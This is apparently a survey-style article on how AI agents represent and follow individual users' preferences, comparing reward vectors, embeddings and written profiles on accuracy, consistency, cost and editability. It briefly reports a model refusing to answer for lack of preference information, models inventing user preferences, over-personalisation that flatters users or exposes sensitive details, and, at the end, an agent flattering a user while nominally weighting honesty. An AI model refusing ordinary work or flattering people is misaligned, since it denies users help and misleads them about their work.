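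Repeating questions can help distinguish noisy labels from real differences in taste. If Ines and her neighbour disagree about a pair and both give the same answers a week later, the disagreement is probably about taste, but if their answers change, it is probably noise. Dong and colleagues note that consistency is difficult to measure without such repeats, and they list it as unknown for the Reddit data. They use reliability coefficients for surveys to suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, but those coefficients don't measure how often a person repeats a choice.

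A repeat rate also has to be converted before it can serve as a ceiling for accuracy. If Ines picks her usual answer 90% of the time, two independent choices match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always predicts her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so using 82% as the ceiling would understate how much personalisation could improve accuracy.

An average can also hide a few people who benefit greatly from personalisation. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model served this user badly, and a separate reward model fixed the problem. If two of the 200 people in the Community Alignment sample were like that and gained 30 points each, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, which is close to the variation between runs. Dong and colleagues therefore argue for reporting each user's accuracy, and they're right that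 an average gain near zero doesn't rule out such cases.

### Too few choices

A weak preference takes many choices to detect. Suppose Ines picks the shorter of two answers 70% of the time. After five choices, there is a 16% chance that most of them favour the longer answer. After 15 choices, the chance is 5%. These figures are for a single quality, length, on which every pair clearly differs. A model with eight features has to estimate eight weights from the same choices.

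Too little data is therefore a plausible explanation for the results on PRISM, where new users often supply only a handful of choices. Ryan and colleagues found some support for this on Chatbot Arena, where the accuracy of their largest prompted judge rose by about 0.8 points per choice as they increased the number of past choices from 2 to 15. However, each step included only people with at least that many choices, so the people changed as well as the amount of data. More examples may also teach the judge about Chatbot Arena users in general.

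Having too few choices per person is a much weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where people with over 200 choices gained nothing. With simulated PersonalLLM users, Dong and colleagues found that GPO needed only 30 to 300 choices to approach the accuracy of models trained on each user's full data. But those simulated users never contradict themselves. If real choices are noisy and tastes differ only slightly, even 250 choices may be too few, so the number needed depends on their quality.

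### The wrong model or the wrong pairs

RBD can use an individual preference only if a weighted sum of the frozen embedding's numbers captures it. The embedding comes from a reward model trained to score answers for everyone. Barreto and colleagues concluded from their simulated users that such training may discard distinctions on which people's opposing tastes cancel out.

Other model classes have not recovered much more individual signal from PRISM, however. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model and supplied written personas, and saw no clear gain. VRF and PLUS scored less than two points above the best models without user information. These small differences are compatible with an individual signal, but they give little reason to think that a linear model missed a large one.

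The pairs themselves may be a bigger limitation. PRISM's replies were short, so users had no chance to show a preference for long ones. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that always choosing the answer with more words predicts 50.8% of choices, almost the same as guessing. Few people may have cared about length, or preferences for short and long answers could have cancelled out. In the second case, individual terms should have helped if the embedding records length in a usable form.

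Ines's exception for medical questions would be even harder to detect. If she had made 225 choices, with a fifth held back for testing and one in ten about medicine, only four or five test pairs would involve the exception, so the test would be unlikely to reveal even a method that captured her rule perfectly.

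## Does a good representation produce consistent behaviour?

Even if a method recovers Ines's rule and correctly predicts her choice between any two answers, an agent that stores this representation could still plan a trip she dislikes, because carrying out a task is different from choosing between two finished answers.

### From choosing an answer to carrying out a task

A model that predicts a user's choice is given both responses, and the user's taste is obviously relevant. An agent has to recognise without being told that a stored preference is relevant, then produce an action that respects it. For example, Ines may ask for a weekend in Porto without mentioning the airline she refuses to fly.

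A task also has many steps. If an agent follows a preference with 95% probability at each of 20 independent steps, it follows the preference throughout the task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. If the agent books the wrong flight, it will plan the hotel and the first dinner around it.

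Xu and colleagues therefore define the aim of personalisation over a whole trajectory, τ, the sequence of states and actions from the request to the end of the task. The best policy for user u has the highest average R_u(τ), where R_u(τ) is the user's satisfaction with the whole trajectory. A trajectory can be bad even when each step looks fine. For example, Ines may always prefer a short question to a long one and still be annoyed by the twentieth short question about her hotel.

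### Measuring consistency

Consistency can be broken into four tests:

- **Repeated runs:** the agent gets the same request from the same user several times, in fresh sessions.
- **Long sessions:** the agent gets the request after more and more unrelated conversation.
- **New tasks:** the agent has to apply a preference it learned in one kind of task to another kind.
- **Separation between users:** the agent gets the same request from people who want different things.

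Answer length makes a simple worked example. Suppose Ines, her neighbour and a third user, Omar, each ask the same four everyday questions.

| User | Words in each answer | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80, 90, 85, 85 | 85 | 4.1 |
| Neighbour | 200, 210, 190, 200 | 200 | 8.2 |
| Omar | 60, 180, 90, 210 | 135 | 71.4 |

To compare two users, divide the gap between their means by their typical spread:

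separation = |mean_1 − mean_2| / √( (s_1² + s_2²) / 2 )

where s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations. For Ines and her neighbour, this is 115 / 6.5, or about 18, so anyone could tell from a single answer which of them had asked. For Ines and Omar it is about 1. Omar's average lies between the other two, but he never gets an answer close to that average. Two of his answers look like Ines's and two look like her neighbour's.

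Four answers give only a rough estimate of spread. If answer lengths are normally distributed, the true standard deviation for Ines could be nearly four times the measured one, or about 15 words, which is still small compared with the 115-word gap.

The measure has to account for conditions in the preference. If Omar has the same rule as Ines, and his second and fourth questions were medical, then answers of 60, 180, 90 and 210 words are what he wants. The standard deviation should then be calculated separately for everyday and medical questions. It is about 21 words for each topic, and the two averages differ by 120 words. Order also matters, because the same four lengths in the order 60, 90, 180, 210 would have the same overall standard deviation but would suggest that the agent was drifting towards longer answers.

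A high separation doesn't show that the agent follows each user's preferences. If the agent swapped the two profiles, so that Ines got 200 words and her neighbour got 85, the separation would still be about 18. A study therefore also needs to measure how far each answer is from what the user wanted.

### Preferences that fade during a conversation

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still follow a user's preference as a conversation gets longer. Its benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics, each paired with a later request for which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated real chats between the preference and the request. A language model judged whether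 each answer followed the preference and was still helpful. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found errors in 5%.

Without a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns. The reminder was a sentence before the final answer. The table shows the results for requests about restaurants while travelling.

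| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The prompt always contained the preference in plain words, so the models failed to use an accurate representation. After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could find and follow the preference, but rarely did so unless reminded to. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that the model could no longer find the preference. Retrieving the most relevant earlier messages and adding them to the prompt worked best for most models.

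PrefEval also found that models recognise a suitable option much more easily than they produce one. In a multiple-choice version, with one option that fits the preference and three that conflict with it, six models chose correctly between 42% and 74% of the time after about 3,000 tokens. At roughly the same length, or ten turns, most models' own answers followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Part of this gap arises because random guessing would score 25% and the options give a clue that a preference is relevant. Models that did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.73), so multiple-choice tests can help rank models even though they greatly overstate how well those models will follow preferences in their own answers.

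Stating more preferences during a conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the original preference more often, even when one of the new ones contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that repeated mentions draw the model's attention to preferences in general. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics, using conversations with at most ten unrelated turns. On the remaining topics, it then followed preferences better than it had with retrieval before fine-tuning, and the improvement carried over to conversations of 70 turns.

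All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores shouldn't be taken to describe current models. The o1-preview result already suggested that models which reason before answering can keep following a preference for much longer. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which used simulated conversations with 1,000 personas, similarly found that frontier models' success with implicit preferences depended more on reasoning than on handling long contexts, though they still struggled. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this task by reinforcement learning outperformed GPT-5.

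*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest benchmark in the series and is harder than the earlier ones. It has a history of about 400,000 tokens for each of 200 users, spread over social media, a chatbot, a calendar and AI companions. Current agents handle only a limited portion of the tasks, and do worst at reordering recommendations and deciding when to act unasked. Agents that repeatedly compress a long history into notes tend to lose information from the middle.

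Two features of the data make it weaker evidence about individuals. Each "user" is a composite, resampled from the pooled records of about ten people with similar interests, so its tastes may be less coherent than a real person's. The researchers also kept a long-term preference only if many events supported it, at least 20 when the evidence was explicit, so they would have dropped an exception like Ines's, which comes up once a month.

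Inserting a stored profile with every request reminds the model of the user's preferences each time, which should prevent much of the decay seen in PrefEval. Reward vectors and embeddings can also enter the model at every step, but no equivalent of PrefEval seems to test whether their influence fades as the conversation grows.

### The same preference in a new room

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated household robots, and its current version tests models from 2026. An agent sees three examples of a person's behaviour, such as washing fruit before cutting it, and then gets a vague instruction in a different room. The researchers count the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct the agent's plan.

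The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which was given logs of the actions rather than video. Placement preferences are rules such as which foods go in the fridge, and their correct plans average about 16 steps. Ordering preferences concern which job comes first, and their correct plans average about 36 steps.

| How GPT-5.5 gets the preference | Errors, placement | Errors, ordering |
|---|---|---|
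| Plans directly from the examples | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| States the preference in words, then plans | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Is told the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

For placement, nearly all the error comes from working out what the person wants. For ordering, much of the error remains even when the agent knows the preference exactly, so a perfect representation still leads to plans with about ten wrong steps out of 36. Stating the preference first helps in both cases, which supports using natural-language profiles, although the paper doesn't compare them with vectors or embeddings.

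In the new-room test, GPT-5.5 named the right ordering preference 87% of the time when the room stayed the same and 78% when it changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, fell from 68% to 52%. Xu, Yang and colleagues argue that a preference put into words no longer depends on what the room looked like. But both models had to put the preference into words, and GPT-5.5 read only logs and never saw the rooms, so its smaller drop may come from the cleaner input.

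In a test without any examples, GPT-5.5 still named the right placement preference 82% of the time, compared with 92% with examples. Most of these preferences are apparently easy to guess, so an agent that treated every user alike would look well personalised. For ordering preferences, accuracy fell from 78% to 19%, so ordering is a much better test of whether an agent can tell users apart.

The paper probably has no measure of how much the agent's behaviour changes when it repeats a task. It reports each error count as an average over three runs, plus or minus a range, and gives 0.14 ± 1.21 for the best case. Error counts can't be negative, so three runs that average 0.14 can differ by at most 0.42. The ± figure therefore probably describes variation between tasks rather than between runs.

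### A vector that selects written notes

A user with dozens of written preferences poses another problem, since the agent has to decide which ones matter now. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use vectors to make that choice. In their method, VARS (Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring), a small model turns conversations into notes that pair a condition with an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". Each note has its own vector, v. The system scores a note as

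score = relevance to the request + (β_L z_long + β_S z_short) · v

and puts the highest-scoring notes in the prompt. The long-term vector z_long persists across sessions. The short-term vector z_short starts each session at zero and gradually forgets older signals. The constants β_L and β_S set how much each counts.

The system updates both vectors after the user's next message. If Ines writes "thanks" after an answer that used her note about medical detail, the vectors move towards that note, and if she writes "redo", they move away from it. The update is smaller if she complains when the system had found a relevant note, because the problem was then probably in how the answer was written. But the bonus doesn't depend on the request, so praise for a detailed answer about tablets also makes the note about detail slightly more likely to appear when she asks about eggs. The system relies on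 the relevance score to keep it out.

The researchers tested VARS on maths and coding problems with 60 simulated users, who had an average of 43 preferences each and took part in 60 sessions. The table shows how often the agent solved the problem, how often it ran out of turns and how much the user had to write.

| What the agent remembers | Solved | Ran out of turns | User's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
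| Nothing | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| All notes | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |
| Notes selected by relevance | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Summaries written after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| Notes selected by VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

Giving the agent every note made it worse at solving problems than giving it none. Selecting notes by relevance alone did little better, and the agent ran out of turns far more often. Hao and colleagues attribute that result to preference overload, in which retrieval without the user's vectors brings in a noisier set as notes build up, and the agent hedges or loses focus. They also found that their 8-billion-parameter agent often treated structured notes as background data and followed ordinary prose more readily. The same preferences can therefore affect behaviour differently depending on how many are in the prompt and how they are worded.

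VARS did slightly better than written summaries, with fewer timeouts (p = 0.046) and less user effort (p = 0.021), but both tests were one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for timeouts. The difference in problems solved could easily be due to chance.

It's also unclear how much the vectors contributed. After 60 sessions, the average length of z_long was only 0.0033. If the notes' vectors have a length of about one, as is common, and β_L is not large, z_long could change a note's score by only about 0.003, enough to reorder only notes that were nearly tied. So small a change seems unlikely to explain the fall in timeouts from 44.3% to 26.4%. In a smaller test with a stronger agent, removing both vectors lowered the share of sessions solved from 74% to 70%, a difference of six out of 150.

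The evidence on separation between users is also weak. Users with more preferences in common had slightly more similar long-term vectors, but the correlation was only 0.04. The agent didn't clearly improve with experience. VARS solved 54.1% of problems in the last 30 sessions, which implies about 56.3% in the first 30. The success rate with summaries fell more, so VARS may have slowed a decline with another cause, such as harder problems in later sessions.

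### Training agents to follow preferences

An agent can also learn to act on preferences during training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on coding and research tasks with deliberately vague instructions. The agent could question a simulated user, who had one of 20 preferences about questions, such as wanting only one at a time or only multiple choice. The researchers used twelve preferences in training and kept the other eight for testing, including preferences for questions in Italian, questions without commas and questions with a joke.

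The reward is the sum of three parts: success at the task, low effort for the user in answering questions, and adherence to the preference. The table shows how leaving parts out affected scores on the coding task, which is to find the functions that need changing. Scores are out of 100 and cover all 20 preferences.

| Training | Task | Low effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
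| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and low effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training the agent only for success made it worse at following preferences, even though the preferences hadn't changed. Without the preference reward, its adherence to one unseen preference, for questions in JSON (a structured data format), fell from about 100% to 30%. Developers who improve an agent's general ability should therefore retest whether it still follows its users' profiles.

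The full reward also improved adherence to the eight unseen preferences. This is good evidence of transfer to new instructions, but weaker evidence about people, because most of these preferences are simple formatting rules that the agent doesn't have to infer from behaviour. The score is also flawed because it counts only sessions where the agent asked something. If a user wants no questions, every counted session is a violation, and an agent that correctly asks none gets no credit. This may partly explain GPT-5's very low score of 13.

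Sun and colleagues then had 33 programmers work with three agents on 100 coding tasks. The programmers said the trained agent respected their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, a higher share than for GPT-5 or the untrained model. But they also complained that questions were repeated, too numerous or in the wrong format. Their overall ratings were 3.75 for the trained agent, 3.79 for GPT-5 and 3.45 for the untrained model. GPT-5 fixed 85% of the problems and the trained agent 71%, so respecting preferences seems to have made up for the trained agent's weaker coding.

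Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, combine two forms of representation. The agent reads a text profile, while the reward model that helps train it uses a learned embedding of the user. Their algorithm, PARPO, scores the quality of the work and its fit to the user separately, then adds the two. For the fit, it tracks each user's average past reward m and standard deviation s, and compares each attempt with the baseline

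b = max( average of the current attempts, m − γs )

where the constant γ sets how far below the user's usual level the baseline may fall. Suppose Ines's rewards usually average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, γ is 1, and three new attempts earn 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Ordinary training would compare them with their average, 0.4, and reinforce the best one. PARPO uses a baseline of 0.6, so it discourages all three. The paper describes the baseline as preventing drift above the user's usual level, but the formula does the reverse and sets a minimum.

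ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, uses a language model to rate personalisation, initiative and procedure out of 5. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, PARPO and its supporting components scored 83% of the available points, compared with 78% for the best competing method. In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts also rated PARPO's answers highest, especially for relevance to the user. However, the experts were judging on behalf of other people, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small.

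The embedding seems to matter little. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, removing the reward model that contains it lowered the score from 77.1% to 76.0%. Removing the whole personalised reward, which also includes a language model's evaluation, lowered it to 72.1%, so most of the reward's benefit probably comes from that evaluation. Removing the agent's memory of useful skills had the largest effect, lowering the score to 70.1%. None of these tests repeated a user's request to the finished agent, so they measure average fit rather than consistency.

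### Side effects and misplaced preferences

Changing one preference often changes other behaviour. In the coding experiments, adding the low-effort reward to the full mix doubled the low-effort score but lowered adherence to preferences by about five points. Giving humour more weight in a reward vector also made replies shorter, and some reward models fine-tuned for each user became worse at safety and reasoning.

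Changing one preference sometimes unavoidably affects other qualities of the answer. If Ines asks for 85 words instead of 200, the agent has to leave something out, and she would probably rather lose the history of blood pressure tablets than the warning about grapefruit. A tester can find out what is lost by changing one preference at a time and measuring how much other qualities, including accuracy, warnings and task success, change relative to the intended one. A reward vector makes this test easy to run because each number can be changed separately, but changing one number may still affect several behaviours.

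An agent can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. If Ines asks for a translation of a three-page letter, her preference for short answers shouldn't turn it into a summary. Jiang and colleagues describe four forms of this problem: mentioning an interest too often, revealing something sensitive or socially awkward, bringing in personal details the request doesn't need, and flattering the user. They suggest there may be an "over-personalization tax", meaning that agents that get better at using personal information also misuse it more. In their own results, though, adding a memory module made the problem worse for some models and better for others.

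PrefEval can't detect most of this, because the preference is relevant to every request in it, so a model that applied every preference to everything would do well. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that reminders and other prompting methods led models to invent user preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user's preferences. A balanced test would include requests like the translation, where the agent should answer as it would without the profile.

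### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare reward vectors, preference embeddings and natural-language profiles on the same agent task. VARS compares ways of selecting text, and Zhang and colleagues use text in the agent and an embedding in the reward model. The studies that compared embeddings with learned reward weights measured how well each predicts choices or picks among finished texts, and those that included written profiles measured only prediction.

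A fair comparison is feasible because the same language model can take all three forms as input. Weights can appear as numbers in the prompt, an embedding can take the place of a few words, and a profile is already text. Researchers would need to give each form the same evidence about each user and the same amount of training. They would also need an agent with no information about the user, to show what personalisation adds, and one with the user's true preferences, to show how much of the remaining error comes from how the agent acts on preferences.

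The choice of preferences to test could decide which representation does best. Rules with exceptions favour text, exact amounts favour weights, and tastes that people can't describe favour embeddings, so the simulated users should have all three kinds. Every agent should be given the four consistency tests, along with requests where the preference is irrelevant.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. If the agent follows preferences in 70% of tasks with one form and 75% with another, the researchers would need about 1,250 independent tasks per form for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tasks from the same user aren't independent, so the study would also need many users.

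Tests with simulated users aren't enough to show whether a good representation produces consistent behaviour, because simulated users have simpler and steadier preferences than most people. Real participants would have to return over several weeks and repeat some of their earlier requests. They should also judge some answers that the agent wrote using another participant's representation, without knowing which ones they are. If participants like those answers as much as the ones written using their own representation, the agent isn't personalising its answers, even if it is consistent.

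## What each form costs

No study has shown that one form makes agents follow preferences more reliably than the others, so developers may well choose a form by how much time and computation it requires. The user spends time making choices or writing about herself. The developer trains the parts that all users share, fits each new user's representation, stores it, and does extra computation at every request. A method that reduces one of these five requirements often increases another.

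### The user's time

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested how few comparisons a person needs to make. Suppose Ines asks what to cook tonight. The paper's method, UserAlign, has a language model write 20 answers and turns each into a list of 64 numbers. It assumes her taste is a weight vector over those numbers. It shows her the answer that scores highest under its current estimate of that vector, next to the answer that could outscore it by the most under any remaining vector. It treats her choice as error-free and discards every vector inconsistent with it.

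UserAlign generates no new answers during this process, so at best it can find the user's favourite among the 20 existing answers. A simple knockout contest would need 19 comparisons to find that favourite.

Of the 960 people recruited online, half were asked to follow their own tastes and the rest to play a persona. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the selected answer to the model's default answer, which is a different measure from pairwise accuracy.

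| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 20 texts | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food, 20 texts | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Game and other art, 40 images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Game and other art, 40 images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An answer picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 44% of the time, so five comparisons produced most of the benefit. UserAlign's lead over random comparisons is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of three or four points. Nobody judged an answer selected for someone else, so some of the benefit may not come from personalization.

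UserAlign also needs new comparisons for every question. Ten comparisons about tonight's dinner don't help with tomorrow's, and Ines is unlikely to make even five just to learn how long to boil an egg. With a stored representation, the same comparisons serve all her later requests. Sessions in the study averaged 7.5 minutes, or about 25 seconds per comparison including the instructions. At that pace, the 15 judgements that Shenfeld and colleagues asked volunteers to make would take about six minutes, and the 50 per new user that *One Adapts to Any* allows for Reddit summaries would take about 21.

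A few past choices per user may be enough. *P-GenRM* (2026), which trains a reward model to write out its judgements, reports 59.8% accuracy on Chatbot Arena data with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. But it is odd that accuracy rises eight points with the third choice and doesn't improve with the fourth, and SynthesizeMe kept improving up to 15 choices on data from the same website.

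A small set of comparisons may also miss exceptions. If one in ten comparisons is about medicine, there is a 35% chance that a set of ten will include none about it. Ines can write her rule in one sentence, which takes less time than a single comparison. Some methods require no work from her. The ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, which matched VPL at picking texts, used only a profile drawn from each user's past content, with no labelled pairs.

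### Fitting each user

Any computer can fit eight weights to 15 choices almost instantly. Fitting a written profile can take far more computation. SynthesizeMe runs two searches, one for good explanations and one for good examples, with ten trials each. With seven choices to explain and three held back, each trial takes up to ten calls to a language model, so one user's profile takes about 200 calls. Summarising Ines's history in a single request would take much less computation, and if she writes the profile herself, the developer has nothing to fit.

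Training part of a language model for each user usually takes the most compute. In *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) try to take the language model out of this step. They first train two components that all users share: an encoder that compresses an answer into 32 numbers, and an adapter that feeds those numbers into the language model so that it can reproduce the answer. For each new preference, they then train a copy of the encoder, without running the language model, to turn a prompt into numbers typical of the preferred answers.

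They report that this cuts the training time for each new preference by 80% to 90% compared with DPO using either LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's parameters, or P-tuning, which trains extra inputs to each layer. Both train few numbers but have to run the whole language model on every pair. On summaries by GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, LoRA took 2.62 hours, P-tuning 3.07 and the new method 0.29. The times for the three main tasks work out to cuts of 77% to 91%. The resulting answers scored as well as LoRA's or slightly better.

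The first stage, which all preferences share, took about 42 hours for GPT-J-6B on eight graphics processors, so the method saves time overall only after about 18 preferences. In a further test with Llama-3-8B and four preferences, the method took about 29 hours in total, compared with 19 for LoRA. But if a million users shared the 42 hours, each user's share would be about 1.2 seconds on one processor.

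A bigger problem is that the "preferences" in these experiments are categories, such as positive film reviews or entertaining summaries, each with at least 50,000 training pairs, which is more than any single user supplies. At the speeds measured on summaries, 50 pairs would take LoRA about five seconds and the new method about half a second, excluding startup time. For a million users, the difference would still be about 10,000 processor hours, but the experiments don't show whether 50 pairs would be enough to train the encoder.

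A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters, avoids training for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes one that converts a user's written profile into a LoRA adapter in a single pass.

### Storage for a million users

If each number takes 4 bytes, a reward vector of eight weights takes 32 bytes of storage and an embedding of 512 numbers takes 2,048. A profile of 200 tokens is about 800 characters of English, or about 800 bytes.

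A private LoRA adapter is much larger. A model such as Llama-2-7B contains many 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. Doing this for two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes 4.19 million numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same adapter size and gives its storage as 8.39 MB at 2 bytes per number.

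| Stored for each user | Size | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weights | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Profile of 200 tokens | 800 bytes | 0.8 GB |
| Embedding of 512 numbers | 2 KB | 2 GB |
| Fifteen past choices, as text | about 32 KB | 32 GB |
| Private LoRA adapter | 8.39 MB | 8.4 TB |

The row for past choices assumes a 50-word prompt and two 150-word answers for each choice. If a developer keeps these choices to refit Ines's weights, they take up a thousand times as much space as the weights. A fixed questionnaire avoids this because each of the user's answers can be stored in one bit.

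Even 8.4 TB fits on a single large hard drive, so disk space is no reason to avoid private adapters. It is harder to have the right adapter in fast memory when its owner sends a request. A graphics processor with 80 GB of memory could hold fewer than 10,000 of them, even with no language model loaded.

Sui and colleagues also question whether users need so many numbers of their own. They trained a separate private adapter for each of many users. From one group of users, they learned 32 directions, 0.8% of the total, which captured 54% to 68% of the changes that other users' adapters made to the model's output, measured by squared size. Much of each private adapter therefore appears to repeat what is in everyone else's.

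The paper's own method, LINEUP, therefore shares 32 small adapters among all users. It uses a person's history to select a few of them, adjusts the mixture for each request, and adds a correction controlled by eight numbers per user. These work like a very small preference embedding and take 16 bytes. The shared parts take 151 MB, so LINEUP needs less storage than private adapters once there are at least 17 users. It chose the same film tag as the user 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% for a model without personalisation.

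However, the eight numbers account for little of that gain. Sui and colleagues still measured 63.4% without the correction these numbers control, because the history had already selected suitable shared adapters. The 16 bytes don't include this selection, which would take a few dozen more numbers to store. The experiments also use a model from 2023 and tasks such as tagging and headline writing, so they provide little evidence about which of two answers a user would choose.

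Some options fall in between. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers per user and gives them to the language model as extra input. Compared with a private adapter, this takes 1/130 of the space and about half the training time per user.

### The cost of every request

A text profile takes little disk space, but the model has to process it with every request. If a million people each send 20 requests a day, a 200-token profile adds 4 billion input tokens a day. At $1 per million input tokens, that would cost $4,000 a day.

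Prompt caching can remove much of this. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers for each token that depend only on that token and the text before it. A server can store these lists and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. For example, an agent may call its model 30 times while planning Ines's weekend in Porto. Without caching, the model processes her 200-token profile 30 times, or 6,000 tokens in all. With caching, it processes the profile once and reads the stored lists on later calls.

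The prompt should start with the instructions that are the same for everyone, followed by Ines's profile and then her request. If her profile comes first, the server can't reuse the common instructions it cached for other users. Methods that select different notes for each request, as CIPHER and VARS do, benefit less from caching because the text keeps changing.

Caching also takes a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 KB per token, so the cached version of an 800-byte profile takes 26 MB, three times as much as a private adapter. For a million users, that would be 26 TB. It therefore makes sense to keep the cache during a session, but to process the profile again when Ines comes back next week.

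Weights and embeddings add very little compute if the language model takes them directly as input, because they take up only about as much space as a few words. Using them in a reward model that picks the best of several answers takes much more. Choosing among 16 answers of 300 tokens means writing 4,800 tokens instead of 300, which takes far more compute than reading a 200-token profile. Multiplying by Ines's weights is a negligible part of that.

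### Replacing the model

Developers often replace their language models, which affects the three forms differently. A developer who retrains the learned features or the embedding's network has to refit every user from stored choices. At 15 choices per user, a million users' records total about 8 billion tokens, or two days' worth of profiles at the rate above, which is affordable.

Weights over named qualities keep their meaning as long as the scores do, so developers don't have to ask Ines again when they switch to a new language model. They still have to train the new model to follow the weights, which took between about 9 and 240 processor hours for models with 7 billion parameters in the experiments described earlier. They only have to do this once for all users, but many developers who rent access to a model can't train it.

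A text profile can be used with a different model without refitting. Ryan and colleagues tested this by building each user's SynthesizeMe prompt with one model and predicting the user's choices with another. On PRISM, accuracy depended mostly on the model making the predictions, which fits the earlier finding that a small Llama's prompts helped GPT-4o-mini. A developer could therefore build profiles with a cheap model and use them with an expensive one, or the reverse. On Chatbot Arena, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's results varied greatly with the model that had built the prompt.

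The prompts in this test could also include past conversations as examples, so the test doesn't show that a short written persona would transfer as well. Five example choices of the length assumed above would also add over 2,000 tokens to each request. A profile that works with a new model may still not improve accuracy enough to justify the added tokens. When Ryan and colleagues tried their method on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM but fell from 68.1% to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena.

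### The five costs side by side

The storage column gives totals for a million users.

| Form | User's effort | Shared training | Fitting each user | Storage | Each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights over named qualities | Setting a few numbers, or making some choices | Reward models, and a language model that obeys the weights | Almost none | 32 MB | A short line in the prompt |
| Weights over learned features | Often 15 to 50 choices | Features learned from many users' choices | A tiny regression | 32 MB, plus past choices | Writing and scoring several answers |
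| Preference embedding | A few labelled pairs, or a history | An encoder and a reward model or language model | One pass through an encoder, or a short training run | 2 GB, plus past choices | A few extra inputs, or scoring several answers |
| Profile written by the user | A few sentences | None | None | 0.8 GB | 200 tokens, mostly avoidable within a session |
| Profile written by a model | None, or some choices | None, or joint training as in PLUS | From one model call to about 200 | 0.8 GB | 200 tokens, or thousands with examples |
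| Private adapter | A history of past activity | Little | Training with the full language model | 8.4 TB | Getting 8.39 MB into fast memory |

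## Can people read, correct and trust the representation?

A compact representation can still be wrong about Ines, and she can correct it only if she can find the mistake. For it to be interpretable, she must be able to read it, what she reads must drive the agent's behaviour, and her edits must change that behaviour as she expects.

Whether people can read, correct and trust a representation are separate questions that need separate tests. To test reading, a researcher can show people a representation and ask them which of two answers the agent will give. Swapping in another user's representation shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on the representation, and changing one item shows what an edit does.

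A representation can be readable, correctable or trustworthy without being all three. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 film recommender that turned its model of each user into sentences, parts of which the user could delete. But the recommender also used numerical weights that the sentences left out, so a user who checked every word still couldn't see everything that affected her recommendations.

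### Does "honesty" measure honesty?

Weights over named qualities are easy to edit, and models trained to follow them do change their answers when the weights change. But the weights are harder to read than they look, because users and the raters who supplied the training data may understand a quality's name differently. Suppose Ines puts a high weight on honesty because she wants to know when her writing is bad. If the raters marked an answer down for honesty only when it invented facts, "This is a lovely cover letter" might score as well as "Your second paragraph is weak", and the agent could flatter her while following her weight exactly.

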